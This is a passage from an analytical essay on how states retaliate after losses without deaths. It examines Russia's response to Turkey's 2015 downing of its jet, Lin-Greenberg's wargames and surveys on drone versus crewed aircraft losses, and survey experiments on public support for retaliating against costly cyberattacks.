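Alongside the sanctions, Russia sent S-400 air-defence missiles and more warplanes to Syria. At his annual news conference on 17 December, Putin said that Turkish aircraft used to violate Syrian airspace all the time and added, "Let them try it now" (Kremlin, *TRANSCRIPT*, 2015). On the scale of replies used here, this was a show of force, and it seems to have worked. Turkey avoided flying close to the border and let reported Russian violations of its airspace pass until the end of January.

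The bombing began almost at once. A monitoring group reported at least 12 air strikes on 25 November in northern Latakia, the Syrian province where the jet had come down (Reuters, *Russia bombards Syrian rebels near site of downed Russian jet*, 2015). A Turkmen commander said Russian warships were also firing missiles into the area. Russian Defence Ministry spokesman Igor Konashenkov linked the bombardment to the rescue, telling the state news agency TASS that Russian bombers and Syrian rocket artillery had delivered "massive strikes" there "as soon as our pilot was safe".

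Air strikes also hit trucks parked near the Syrian town of Azaz, further east, about three kilometres from a Turkish border crossing. Witnesses and monitors thought the planes were Russian. A local activist said three people had died and six had been hurt, most of them truck drivers, according to an AFP report carried by the Lebanese site Naharnet. A Turkish newspaper later counted seven dead. The activist said the trucks carried aid and goods for sale, while other reports mentioned weapons.

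It is hard to say how much of this was retaliation. Russia had been bombing the same part of Latakia before it lost the jet, in support of a Syrian army offensive, and would probably have continued anyway. Konashenkov also claimed that the strikes had helped Syrian troops take control of the mountains there, according to Business Recorder's *Russia says destroyed Syria rebels in area where jet brought down*. Rebels in that area had killed Peshkov and Pozynich, so Russia was partly punishing the killers, which it had reason to do even without a grievance against Turkey.

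Still, the Center for American Progress concludes that Russia "obliterated" the Turkmen brigades both to weaken Assad's enemies and to hit back at Turkey. Both motives seem likely. The attack near Azaz would be a clearer example of retaliation against Turkey's partners, because the drivers had no known part in killing the two Russians. But it is less certain who carried out that attack, and rebel supply lines were a military target anyway.

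Turkey had armed and funded these rebel groups and staked its prestige on them, so Russia could damage Turkish interests by striking them without firing at Turkish soldiers. It could also describe every strike as part of a war it was already fighting. Russia showed no restraint toward the rebels and drivers it struck. An analyst who counts only strikes on the attacker's own territory would record Russia's response as peaceful, while one who counts every later strike would treat some ordinary war fighting as retaliation for the Su-24.

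### Why Russia spared Turkey itself

Putin partly explained his restraint in his annual address on 3 December. He said Turkey would not get "a nervous or hysterical reaction from us" or a response "meant for show", and he ruled out sabre-rattling. But he also said that anyone who thought Russia would stop at a ban on tomato imports after a "heinous war crime" was deluded, and that Turkey would regret what it had done (Hobson, 2015, *Putin to Turkey on Warplane*).

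Putin cited the deaths to justify more punishment, but presented Russia's choice not to strike Turkey militarily as self-control. He did not call a strike disproportionate, as Trump later did, or mention how many Turks it might kill. His reasons therefore remain unclear. Outsiders know far less about the Kremlin's discussions than about the White House's in June 2019, and must infer most of the explanation from Russia's actions.

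Turkey's NATO membership is the explanation that best fits Russia's conduct. Under the alliance's founding treaty, members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. This commitment covers Turkish territory but not the Turkmen rebels and lorries that Russia bombed in Syria. Putin was furious that Turkey went to NATO after the shootdown, and complained on 17 December that the Turks "immediately ran to Brussels" instead of telephoning Moscow. Nephew argued in *Russia Sanctions on Turkey* (2015) that a confrontation with Turkey, and ultimately with NATO, was not in Russia's interest at the time. The allies might have refused to fight over Syria, but Russia had strong reason not to test them.

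Russia's campaign in Syria was another reason for restraint. Russia had intervened there to save Assad, and a war with Turkey would have drawn forces away from that task. The shootdown also gave Russia an occasion to bring in S-400s and shut Turkey's air force out of northern Syria. The Center for American Progress judged that the crisis had almost completely removed Turkey from the Syrian theatre. Russia therefore got much of what it might have wanted from a strike without the danger of attacking a NATO member.

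Trade explains the form of the sanctions better than it explains the lack of a strike. Russia sold Turkey about $25 billion of goods in 2014 and bought only about $6 billion. It was short of hard currency, and Putin told the December news conference that the economy had shrunk by 3.7 per cent and that oil was at $38 a barrel, when the government had based its budget on $50. Nephew concluded that Russia wanted to punish Turkey but could not afford a real break in trade. Turkey got more than half its gas from Russia, so cutting the supply would have been a powerful punishment, but Russia needed the income. An attack on Turkey would have put the same income at risk. Still, Russia was willing to lose some business, since it gave up tourism and joint projects as well as years of improving relations.

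Another possible reason is that Syrian rebels, not Turkish soldiers, killed the two men. Governments often treat a death caused by an enemy's client as less serious than one caused by the enemy itself. The rebels' role may have made it easier for Moscow to bomb Latakia, where the killers were, rather than Turkey, but there is little sign that Putin blamed Turkey less because of it. He didn't make the distinction in public, saying of the Turks, "They shot down a warplane and our people were killed." The rebels belonged to Turkmen brigades that depended on Turkish training and supplies, and Alparslan Çelik, the deputy commander who first claimed that his men had shot both airmen, was a Turkish citizen. Russia later demanded that Turkey arrest him.

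A government that dominates its domestic media, as Putin's did, may also find it easier to hold back, because it can hide deaths or keep the public from demanding revenge. Russia clearly did not hide its deaths in this case. It made Peshkov a Hero of the Russian Federation, its highest honour, and about 10,000 people attended his funeral. Schumacher (2015) reported in *Putin* that Putin spoke to two widows of soldiers killed in Syria before he began his address. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) described the address as a chance to reinforce his "tough guy" image. It is plausible that friendly television coverage let him pass off sanctions as toughness, where a leader with more critical media might have faced demands for a strike. But nothing in his conduct that winter shows that the public was pressing for war or that the government was trying to calm it, and if anything, Putin himself was stirring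 up anger at Turkey.

The Russian leadership may also have known that its pilots had provoked the shootdown. In early October one Russian fighter had entered Turkish airspace, and others had locked their radar onto Turkish jets over the following two days. Nephew accepts that this might have played a part, but he thinks fear of a war with NATO is a more likely explanation. Other states have also held back after deaths, for their own reasons, and a single case cannot show which of Russia's reasons mattered most. Explanations based on NATO and Syria have the advantage of accounting for both Russia's restraint toward Turkey and its bombing of Turkey's partners.

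### Erdoğan's letter

To end the crisis, Russia demanded that Turkey accept responsibility, apologise and pay compensation. Putin's remarks in December suggest that the apology mattered to him in its own right. He said that, apart from the deaths, he was angry that Turkey had acted against a country willing to cooperate. He thought the Turks would have telephoned to straighten things out if the shootdown had been an accident.

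For seven months, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan refused to apologise. In June 2016 he wrote to Putin. In the Kremlin's version of the letter, quoted by TASS, he said that Turkey had never planned to shoot down a Russian plane, offered condolences to the family of the dead pilot, Peshkov, and added, "I am sorry." He also described Turkey's effort to recover the pilot's body from the Syrian opposition.

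Moscow called this an apology. Erdoğan's foreign policy adviser, İbrahim Kalın, said that the president had only expressed sorrow, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Putin says Turkey ‘apologized’ for downing of Russian jet*. RFE/RL's *Erdogan Expresses Regret Over Russian Pilot's Death* (2016) also noted that Erdoğan seemed to stop short of apologising for the shootdown itself. The wording allowed Erdoğan to tell the Turkish public that he regretted a man's death without conceding that Turkey had been wrong to fire, and allowed Putin to tell Russians that he had received the apology he demanded.

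On 29 June, Putin telephoned Erdoğan and told him that the letter had made it possible to end the crisis, according to AZERTAC's *Kremlin releases statement on Putin-Erdogan phone talk*. The two men agreed to revive relations, which allowed Russia to begin lifting its sanctions.

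## Why do officers answer the loss of a drone more mildly?

The two aircraft that Turkey shot down in 2015 differed in too many ways to show how much the crew mattered. Lin-Greenberg instead ran wargames of an invented crisis, varying only whether the lost aircraft had a crew or was a drone. Every team that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and no team that lost a drone did.

He tested the idea that states respond less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. He calls this remote-controlled restraint and proposes two mechanisms that could produce it.

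### Cold calculation and anger

Under the instrumental mechanism, a government retaliates to prevent the next attack, either by threatening to hurt the attacker or by destroying the weapons it would use. The reply should roughly match the harm, because a much larger one could provoke a larger counterblow. Losing a drone does little harm, so the reply should be small. Governments also retaliate to protect their reputation, since a state that lets an attack pass may look weak in the next crisis, and its leaders may look weak to voters. Lin-Greenberg therefore predicted that people who had lost a drone would talk less about degrading the enemy's forces and protecting their country's reputation for resolve than people who had lost a crewed aircraft.

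The emotional mechanism is a reaction to a wrong already done. Killing people causes anger, and anger makes people want revenge. Experiments have found that angry people take more risks when avenging a past harm, so anger might lead a government to order a strike it would otherwise think too dangerous. If losing a machine causes less anger, it should lead to less talk of punishment and more caution.

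Both mechanisms predict a milder reply to the loss of a cheap drone, but their predictions differ for an expensive one. A government that calculates its response has reason to react strongly to a costly loss even if nobody was near the drone, while one that reacts out of anger at deaths has less reason to.

### Seven teams, one crisis

*Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) describes wargames held at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. The players included enlisted personnel and at least one Defense Department civilian as well as officers, and half had worked in air defence or with drones. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. There was no opposing team.

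In the scenario, Dakastan is an American ally in Central Asia that hosts a US air base. It disputes a resource-rich border region with its autocratic neighbour, Katunia. A Katunian missile destroys an American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three that it was an MC-12 Liberty whose crew of four had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

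All four drone teams responded, but none used force. One moved its reconnaissance flights away from the border and wanted diplomats to condemn the shootdown. The second planned to condemn Katunia at the United Nations, threaten sanctions unless it withdrew its anti-aircraft systems from the border, and escort future drones with fighters. (The United States reacted similarly in 2012, after Iran reportedly tried to shoot down a Predator. According to Military Times, the United States sent diplomatic notes and had F-22 fighters escort later flights.) The third team raised the alert level of American forces and flew another reconnaissance mission, and the fourth sent aircraft on a show of force near the disputed region. The second team also threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again.

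All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes. Two chose Katunian military facilities as targets, and the third planned to hit any forces that interfered with recovering the bodies. Two of the three would have sent troops into Katunia to bring back the bodies.

Seven teams is a very small sample, and Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical significance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whichever aircraft they had lost, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed games once in 35 times. The games therefore give fair evidence that whether the aircraft was crewed affected these players' choices, but very little evidence of how large the effect would be in a real crisis.

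The teams' choices also help to separate the effect of deaths already suffered from that of deaths a retaliatory strike might cause. Players on both the drone teams and the crewed-aircraft teams worried about killing Katunians. A fighter pilot on a drone team warned that air strikes carried a "high risk of casualties", and another player thought that bombing the wreckage might kill Katunian troops. One crewed-aircraft team addressed this concern by targeting military hangars, where it expected few deaths. The drone teams could have chosen the same kind of target, but none did. Expected deaths were therefore probably not the only thing holding them back, although they also feared that Katunia would respond to any strike.

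### What the players said

Note-takers recorded each team's discussion, and Lin-Greenberg checked the notes for the concerns his theory predicted.

| Concern raised | Drone teams (of 4) | Crewed-aircraft teams (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Punishing Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The prediction about reputation was wrong. Three of the four teams that had lost a drone worried about looking weak, a slightly higher share than among the teams that had lost a crew. One player on a drone-loss team said, "Yes, they destroyed only material, but we need to deter future activity." Another warned that the enemy would take advantage if the United States did nothing.

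Teams that lost a drone and teams that lost a crew both wanted to appear resolute, but a show of force seemed enough to protect the country's reputation after the loss of a Predator and not after the deaths of four Americans. One drone team considered both bombing the missile site and doing nothing, then settled on a display of air power because it would show, without an attack, that the United States could destroy the site. On a team that had lost a crew, a marine dismissed an embargo because it "makes us look weak".

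The wish to weaken Katunia's forces separates the two groups perfectly, but this supports the instrumental mechanism less strongly than it appears to, because a team that has decided to bomb air defences will naturally describe its purpose as weakening them. The missile site was also equally dangerous to the next aircraft whether it had shot down a drone or a crewed plane, and some players who had lost a drone feared that the next target might have people aboard. A purely forward-looking planner might therefore have wanted to destroy the site in either case. The players seem to have judged the danger partly by whether the site had already killed people, so their calculation was not entirely separate from their feelings about the dead.

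Evidence for the emotional mechanism is easy to find in the notes. Players who had lost a drone made jokes. One asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", and another suggested sending Katunia a bill. Where a crew had died, an Army colonel said that "the gloves are off", and an Air Force officer called recovering the bodies "an automatic choice". But only two of the three crewed-aircraft teams expressed a wish to punish Katunia, and the third recommended strikes without expressing one. Nobody in any game used words such as "vengeance". Lin-Greenberg suggests that training in the law of armed conflict may discourage such language, in which case the notes would understate how angry the players were. It is also hard to know how much anger the deaths of four fictional crew members can cause in half an hour.

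Some officers still argued for restraint after deaths. On one crewed-aircraft team, a cyber operations officer wanted to move forces into position first and use force only if Katunia's behaviour did not change. An aviator insisted on hitting the type of missile system that had fired, while an Army officer wanted to destroy a whole company of launchers or the enemy's command posts. The team chose to strike a single missile site from an aircraft that would stay in Dakastani airspace, and to ask for the bodies through diplomats instead of sending troops.

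### When the crew survives

The crew always died in the games, but Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario in which the pilot's fate varied. Some officers read about the loss of a drone, and others about the loss of a crewed aircraft whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. They chose one of five responses, scored from 1 to 5: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, officers chose harsher responses for a crewed aircraft than for a drone, even when the pilot survived.

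*Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg's doctoral dissertation (2019), gives detailed figures for separate samples of 78 officers and 1,609 members of the American public. Both groups considered a scenario in which a rival shot down an aircraft in international airspace. The aircraft was either a U-2 spy plane with one pilot or a Global Hawk, the type of drone that Iran destroyed in 2019. The public results below combine responses about militarily weak and strong rivals.

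| What happened | Officers' average reply | Officers choosing a strike | Public's average reply | Public choosing a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot died | 4.24 | 57% | 3.49 | 27% |
| Enemy captured pilot | 3.74 | 26% | 3.44 | 21% |
| US forces rescued pilot | 3.68 | 32% | 3.22 | 16% |
| Drone, no pilot | 3.11 | 21% | 2.57 | 8% |

(The dissertation prints the officers' average for a rescued pilot as 3.87, but the percentages beside it work out at 3.68.)

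On average, having a pilot aboard made responses much stronger even when he survived. Officers' responses were 0.58 points stronger for a rescued pilot than for a drone, and another 0.55 points stronger for a dead pilot. Among the public, the step from a drone to a rescued pilot accounted for about 70 per cent of the total difference between a drone and a dead pilot. The public result is firmer, because with only about 20 officers in each group, a difference of 0.58 could easily be chance.

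An average, however, treats the step from a protest to sanctions as equal to the step from a show of force to a strike, and only the second involves a decision to use force, which is what a casualty threshold is about. The share of officers who wanted an air strike rose from 21 per cent for a drone to 32 per cent for a rescued pilot and 57 per cent for a dead one. The public's answers followed the same pattern less steeply. Having people aboard therefore seems to make responses harsher in general, while deaths do more to turn a harsh response into a forceful one. "Casualty threshold" is a reasonable name for how these officers decided whether to use force, but it leaves out much of what drove their choices among the milder options.

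Lin-Greenberg offers two reasons why officers respond more strongly to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the crew survives. Firing a missile at a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill, and the attacker deserves no credit for the pilot's escape, which looks like luck. Officers may also have assumed that the crewed aircraft cost more.

When the enemy held the pilot, only 26 per cent of officers wanted a strike, while 42 per cent wanted a show of force, the highest share for that reply in any group. One officer explained that the aim was to get the American back, which an attack would probably not achieve. A prisoner may therefore prolong a crisis while making a strike less attractive. In 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, a summit between Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev fell through, though nobody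 had died. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that he believes the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone.

The officers also explained their choices in writing, and their explanations support the instrumental mechanism more than the emotional one. When the pilot had died, 65 per cent wrote mainly about showing resolve or protecting American interests, compared with 42 per cent each for a captured pilot, a rescued pilot and a drone. Few officers mentioned emotions. None who read about the Global Hawk dismissed its loss as low-stakes, whereas 37 per cent of the public did. One member of the public wrote "No Blood, No Foul", but one lieutenant colonel argued that whether the aircraft had a pilot "should be immaterial to the policy response".

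Four of the 19 officers who read about the drone wanted an air strike. They were only answering a questionnaire, but some American officers are evidently willing to recommend force after a non-fatal attack.

### From a Predator to a president

The players in the wargames placed little value on the drone they had lost. One called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", and another joked that Katunia was helping the Air Force to retire its older models. By contrast, teams that had lost the MC-12 never mentioned its price. The drone teams may therefore have shown restraint partly because they cared little about losing an old and fairly cheap aircraft.

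One Army officer on a drone team said that if the United States had lost an "extremely sensitive aircraft", it could send in special forces or carry out a strike. He was discussing the wreckage, so the purpose would have been to keep secrets from Katunia rather than to punish it. Even so, he was considering an American strike on Katunian soil after an attack that had killed nobody. His team rejected the idea because a Predator held few secrets. Planners might well decide differently about a more valuable asset, but neither the games nor the surveys varied the drone's value to test this.

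Officers in the survey answered questions about the much more expensive Global Hawk, and some chose strikes. This suggests that a drone's value may matter, but the comparison with the wargames does not isolate its effect. Survey respondents answered alone and picked from a list that included an air strike, while wargame teams argued and wrote their own plans. The list also went no further than a limited strike, so the survey could not show whether a death made anyone want a wider war.

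Military planners do not make the final decision either. Lin-Greenberg accepts that elected leaders may pay more attention to public opinion than officers do, which could make them milder. In a 2016 survey, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked people to imagine that an enemy had shot down one of their aircraft. It then asked whether they would shoot down the next aircraft, crewed or not, that the enemy flew into disputed territory. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* found that respondents who had served in the military were more willing than others to do so after losing a drone, but no more willing after losing a crewed aircraft. Military service apparently narrows the difference between responses to the two losses, so tests on officers may understate how much civilians care whether an aircraft has a crew. But civilian leaders can also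 be more aggressive than wargame players. In June 2019, Bolton pressed for strikes over the loss of a drone, and Trump at first agreed.

The fictional setting removes other real-world pressures. Lin-Greenberg used invented countries so that officers could speak without revealing secrets, and he supplied background on their armed forces, politics and allies. But players have no history with an invented country such as Katunia, and their mistakes can't start a war. Low stakes can make people bolder than in real life, which could inflate the number of strikes. Players might also have misjudged the enemy's strength, but that seems to matter less than whether a crew was aboard. In the public survey, average responses to a weak and a strong rival differed by less than 0.2 points in every condition.

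A scripted scenario also covers only one incident. Amer Alnajar, reviewing Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book *The Remote Revolution* in the Journal of Peace Research, objects that its evidence comes "one incident at a time" while its policy advice concerns whole conflicts. The book argues that drones lead to more frequent but milder confrontations, partly because leaders risk machines more readily than people. Alnajar points out that it never adds up the two effects, so drones might make each incident less violent and still increase violence overall. This objection matters less when asking how a government answers a single loss, but it becomes serious when an attacker relies on mild replies to carry out repeated attacks.

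The book adds surveys and historical case studies, but its wargames still involve 28 players, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with new players. Lin-Greenberg presented the same contrast between drone teams and crewed-aircraft teams in a talk at Boston University in February 2026, according to Vercesi's account, *The Remote Revolution*. The publisher claims, in a summary on the MIT Security Studies Program's page *The Remote Revolution* (2025), that the findings "prove conclusively" that drones are less destabilising than people think. Lin-Greenberg is more careful and calls his predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic".

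Lin-Greenberg's players also had time to notice that nobody had died, and to joke about it. In a separate RAND wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The restraint Lin-Greenberg describes depends on a person weighing the loss before anyone fires back, so forces that let machines respond first may not show it.

### Indians, Israelis and the Chinese army

The CNAS survey provides the best comparison between countries. Among 259 Americans recruited online, 23 per cent would have shot down the enemy's next plane after losing a drone, and 64 per cent after losing a crewed aircraft. Respondents were not told whether anyone aboard had died, so the difference reflects both the presence of a crew and whatever they imagined had happened to it.

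Among 263 Indians recruited in the same way, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They were much more willing than the Americans to escalate over a drone. CNAS suggests that years of clashes with Pakistan over Kashmir have made Indians more used to cross-border violence and more willing to answer small attacks. The survey did not test this explanation, and people who take online surveys for money do not represent India. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that American restraint over drones is universal, since a public with an active territorial dispute may care less about whether an aircraft had a pilot aboard.

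CNAS also surveyed 656 people, many with experience of drones or military service, through its own mailing lists and social media. The 102 who lived outside the United States answered almost exactly as the Americans did. This is limited evidence of a universal rule, because people who follow a Washington think tank are likely to share some of its assumptions.

Governments' behaviour is also mixed. In May 2017, after militants based in Pakistan attacked Iranian security forces, Iranian officials publicly threatened to strike Pakistani territory. In June, Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace, and Iran made no public comment. Lin-Greenberg cites the contrast in support of his theory, though Iran also had a weaker grievance in the second case because its drone had crossed into another country. Israel's conduct in February 2018 fits the survey finding about survivors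 better. Syria shot down an Israeli F-16 whose pilot lived, and Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences in response. The presence of a crew may have influenced that response, but so may the loss of a valuable fighter.

Most newer international research addresses a different question. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, surveyed Italians, Poles and Germans about using drones to attack, not about losing them. For *Cheap fights, credible threats*, Amy Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers to study whether drones make threats more believable. A recent experiment described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* included Chinese respondents, which shows that such surveys are possible in China. It measured support for autonomous weapons, not views on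 how China should respond if someone destroyed one.

China's official position contradicts the idea of remote-controlled restraint, in which the loss of a drone draws a milder response. In October 2013, Japanese media reported that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had approved a plan to shoot down foreign drones that entered Japan's airspace and ignored warnings. Geng Yansheng, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, replied that this would be an act of war and that China would strike back, according to China Daily's *Chinese drone training in line with international law, practice* (2013). VOA quoted him as referring to "shooting down aircraft", with no exception for drones. After Taiwan fired on a mainland drone, Fu Qianshao, a retired equipment specialist from the Chinese air force, told the South China Morning Post that shooting directly at a drone was a military action that raised tensions,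 whether or not it hit (*Risk of a military clash rises in Taiwan Strait*).

Geng was trying to deter Japan, and a government that wants to protect its drones has every reason to say it would fight over them. His threat is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would do after losing one. The evidence on the other side is no better, since it rests on one conversation. Lin-Greenberg told Military Times in 2019 that he had not run his study with foreign officers, but had once met a retired Chinese officer, roughly equivalent to a one-star general, who talked about casualties and about crewed and uncrewed aircraft much as American officers do.

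Chinese leaders would also have more control than American leaders over public anger. The Communist Party could keep the loss of a drone, or even a crewed aircraft, out of the news if it wanted a quiet response, or use the official newspapers to stir up nationalist feeling before retaliating.

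## Can costly damage provoke as much as deaths?

Lin-Greenberg's players could joke about losing a Predator partly because it was cheap. A power station or a large data centre can cost hundreds of times as much, and a government might take its destruction far more seriously even if nobody was inside. The most useful evidence on whether economic damage can provoke as much as deaths comes from surveys about cyberattacks. A cyberattack can do great economic damage without killing anyone, so researchers can vary the damage and the deaths separately.

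### An exchange rate between money and lives

Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, tested Americans' reactions with a conjoint experiment, in which people read about invented attacks whose features the researchers varied at random. These features included the deaths, the economic damage, the attacker, the target and the attacker's reasons. Because each feature varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much it changed the response people wanted.

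Respondents wanted harsher retaliation as deaths or economic damage increased, and large numbers of deaths produced the harshest demands. But according to Inkstick Media's summary of the results, respondents thought billions of dollars of damage warranted about the same retaliation as several deaths. So a non-fatal attack can provoke the public as much as a fatal one if it is costly enough.

The damage has to be very costly, though. If, for illustration, "billions" means $2 billion and "several" means five, each death counts for as much as $400 million of damage. The $130 million Global Hawk that Iran shot down would then count for less than one death, while a data centre that cost several billion dollars would count for several. This arithmetic gives only a sense of scale, because Leal and Musgrave found that support for a harsh reply does not rise in proportion to the damage.

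They also found "no bright line between a severe and a less-severe attack". This counts against the argument, drawn from Schelling, that the break between no deaths and some deaths stands out. If the public saw such a break, support for harsh retaliation should jump at the first death, but it seems to climb gradually. However, average support can hide individual thresholds. If one person would retaliate harshly after a single death, another after a billion dollars of damage and a third only after a hundred deaths, their combined support would rise gradually even though each had a clear threshold. One leader usually decides whether to strike, and that leader's own threshold may be sharp.

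Respondents generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack, and supported going further only as the harm grew. "The same retaliation as several deaths" may therefore mean a bigger cyber operation, which ranks below the use of force on the response scale used here. The results also don't show that costly damage makes people want air strikes.

### Seven deaths or stolen money

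In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues found what looks like a much sharper threshold. In October 2018 they surveyed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel, most of whom first watched a realistic news bulletin about a terrorist attack on their country's railways. In some bulletins a train had derailed, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In others the attackers had stolen tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Each outcome had two versions, one with a cyberattack and one with a conventional attack. Viewers then rated, from 1 to 6, their support for missile strikes and cyber strikes on the attacker's military and civilian targets.

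The non-fatal cyberattack produced the least support for strikes, about 0.4 points less than the fatal conventional attack. When a cyberattack killed people, support was as high as after a conventional attack. Shandler and colleagues call this a "lethality threshold" and conclude that conventional terrorism has none, since people were ready to retaliate for a physical attack even if nobody had died. The finding on conventional attacks is more relevant to a missile strike on a building, and it counts against a casualty threshold.

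It also seems to contradict Lin-Greenberg's survey of the American public, in which a pilot's death produced much more support for a strike than the loss of a drone. But those respondents read about a military aircraft in international airspace, while the viewers in this study saw an attack on civilians in their own country. When an attack happens at home, people may care less about whether anyone died.

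This study has several limits. Its non-fatal cyberattack involved theft, which is a poor substitute for destruction, and Shandler and colleagues accept that people may have regarded it as ordinary cybercrime. The tens of millions of dollars at stake were also a small fraction of the billions that Leal and Musgrave's respondents equated with several deaths, so the two studies are compatible. The gap of 0.4 points is modest, since each step to the right on a seven-point political scale raised support for strikes by 0.2 to 0.3 points, and two steps would make up the difference. Most of the effect came from the British and Israeli respondents, while Americans' answers hardly varied with the kind of attack.

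People who watched no bulletin supported strikes as strongly as those who had seen a fatal conventional attack. Shandler and colleagues ran a follow-up survey of 737 people to find out why, and learned that people given no details imagined an attack with many deaths. If pollsters ask about retaliation for "an attack" without specifying that it killed nobody, their results will therefore tend to overstate public support for retaliating after a non-fatal one.

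Anger explained a substantial part of the support for strikes in this study, while anxiety and a sense of threat did not. This fits Lin-Greenberg's emotional mechanism better than his officers' written explanations did. Shandler and colleagues suggest that a government could encourage public anger if it wants to retaliate, or try to calm it if it doesn't. A leader who wanted to bomb another country for attacking an empty building might therefore be able to create some of the public support that deaths would otherwise have produced.

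### Hacked or bombed

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people care how an attacker does damage as well as how much. They described the experiment in Good Authority shortly before the Trump administration published its 2018 nuclear policy review. Almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs, read about an attack on critical infrastructure such as water or energy facilities. The scenarios varied in their consequences and in whether the attacker used computers, aircraft or nuclear weapons.

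When an attack had killed thousands of Americans, 42 per cent of respondents supported retaliatory air strikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 per cent if it was conventional and 62 per cent if it was nuclear. Kreps and Schneider suggest that Americans may have struggled to imagine a deadly cyberattack because they had never experienced one. Other possible reasons they give are that it is harder to tell who is responsible for a cyberattack, that deaths from a failed water supply may come days later, and that there are no explosions to cause immediate fear.

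Shandler and colleagues found no such difference once people had died. The bulletins may have contributed to this result, because someone who has watched a report of a derailed train has less to imagine. Their measure of support may also have hidden a difference, because it combined cyber strikes with missile strikes. A person who wanted to answer hacking with hacking and bombs with missiles could have received a similar score in both cases. Kreps and Schneider's percentages refer only to air strikes.

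Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, argue that support for retaliation depends mainly on how covert an attack is. Their survey varied the type and scale of the attack, how certain the government was about who did it, and how long it took to find out. People were less willing to retaliate when the attacker's identity was uncertain or took a long time to establish, for both physical attacks and cyberattacks. On this view, people are lenient about hacking largely because hackers usually hide their identity. *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, an experiment with 2,025 Americans, also found that support for retaliation fell when the attacker's identity was less certain, although respondents gave the benefit of the doubt more readily to allies than to rivals.

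If covertness is the main reason for leniency, an attacker who fires a missile at a data centre can expect little leniency. Investigators would probably identify the attacker from radar and debris within hours. A fire started by unknown saboteurs could do the same damage and provoke a much weaker reaction.

Hedgecock and Sukin found no evidence that the scale of the attack mattered, because support for retaliation was high whether the attack was large or small. This conflicts with the findings of Leal and Musgrave and of Shandler and colleagues. Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. If people believe that even a small attack deserves some reply but a large one deserves a harsher reply, scale would have little effect on whether they want to retaliate but a clear effect on how severely.

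| Study | Did greater harm increase support for retaliation? | Did it matter whether the attack was cyber or physical? |
|---|---|---|
| Leal and Musgrave | Yes, whether the harm was deaths or economic damage | Not tested, since every attack was a cyberattack |
| Shandler and colleagues | Yes for cyberattacks; they concluded that physical attacks had no such threshold | Only if nobody died |
| Kreps and Schneider, in Good Authority | Their main comparison held the harm constant | Yes, even with thousands dead |
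| Hedgecock and Sukin | No | How covert the attack was mattered more |

A newer experiment measured the chance of escalation separately from its severity. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked cadets at the US Military Academy about attacks that a state could deny, either because it used a cyberattack or because it acted through an armed group it sponsored. The cadets were more likely to escalate after these attacks than after open ones, but they chose less intense responses. Sukin and Hedgecock reason that a deniable attack begins at a low level of conflict, where escalating a step further has minor consequences and still leaves the two sides far from war. An attacker who kills nobody and denies responsibility may therefore avoid an air strike but still face some escalation.

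### What leaders do

For cyberattacks that kill nobody, American leaders have mostly behaved as the public says it would prefer, even though survey respondents don't give the orders or live with the consequences if the enemy hits back. Kreps and Schneider note that the United States has usually answered hacking with diplomatic, legal or economic measures. They also cite evidence from wargames that American decision-makers are more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to respond with military force.

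The public seems comfortable with restraint after cyberattacks. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had used software from the company SolarWinds to get into American government networks. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* describes a poll of 2,500 Americans in which more than 57 per cent preferred a non-offensive response. In an earlier survey experiment with 800 people, described by The Monkey Cage (2018), about 52 per cent chose to de-escalate after a cyber incident, 30 per cent wanted minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent wanted offensive action.

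Governments elsewhere have shown similar restraint. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) cites research on real incidents, along with surveys and simulations, that found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* summarises decades of research and concludes that digital conflict does not typically lead to escalation. In *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, Marks (2019) reported that the American public might even press leaders to show restraint.

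These incidents don't show how a leader would respond to very costly damage, because most of them destroyed little. Shandler and colleagues give two examples of muted public responses. Israel said in 2020 that it had stopped an attempt, reportedly linked to Iran, to add chlorine to its water supply, and Russian hackers got into the control rooms of American power plants but didn't shut off the power. A fair test would need a non-fatal attack that destroyed billions of dollars of property and that the victim could confidently blame on another state. The best test would be a physical attack, because the use of hacking might itself explain a mild response to a cyberattack.

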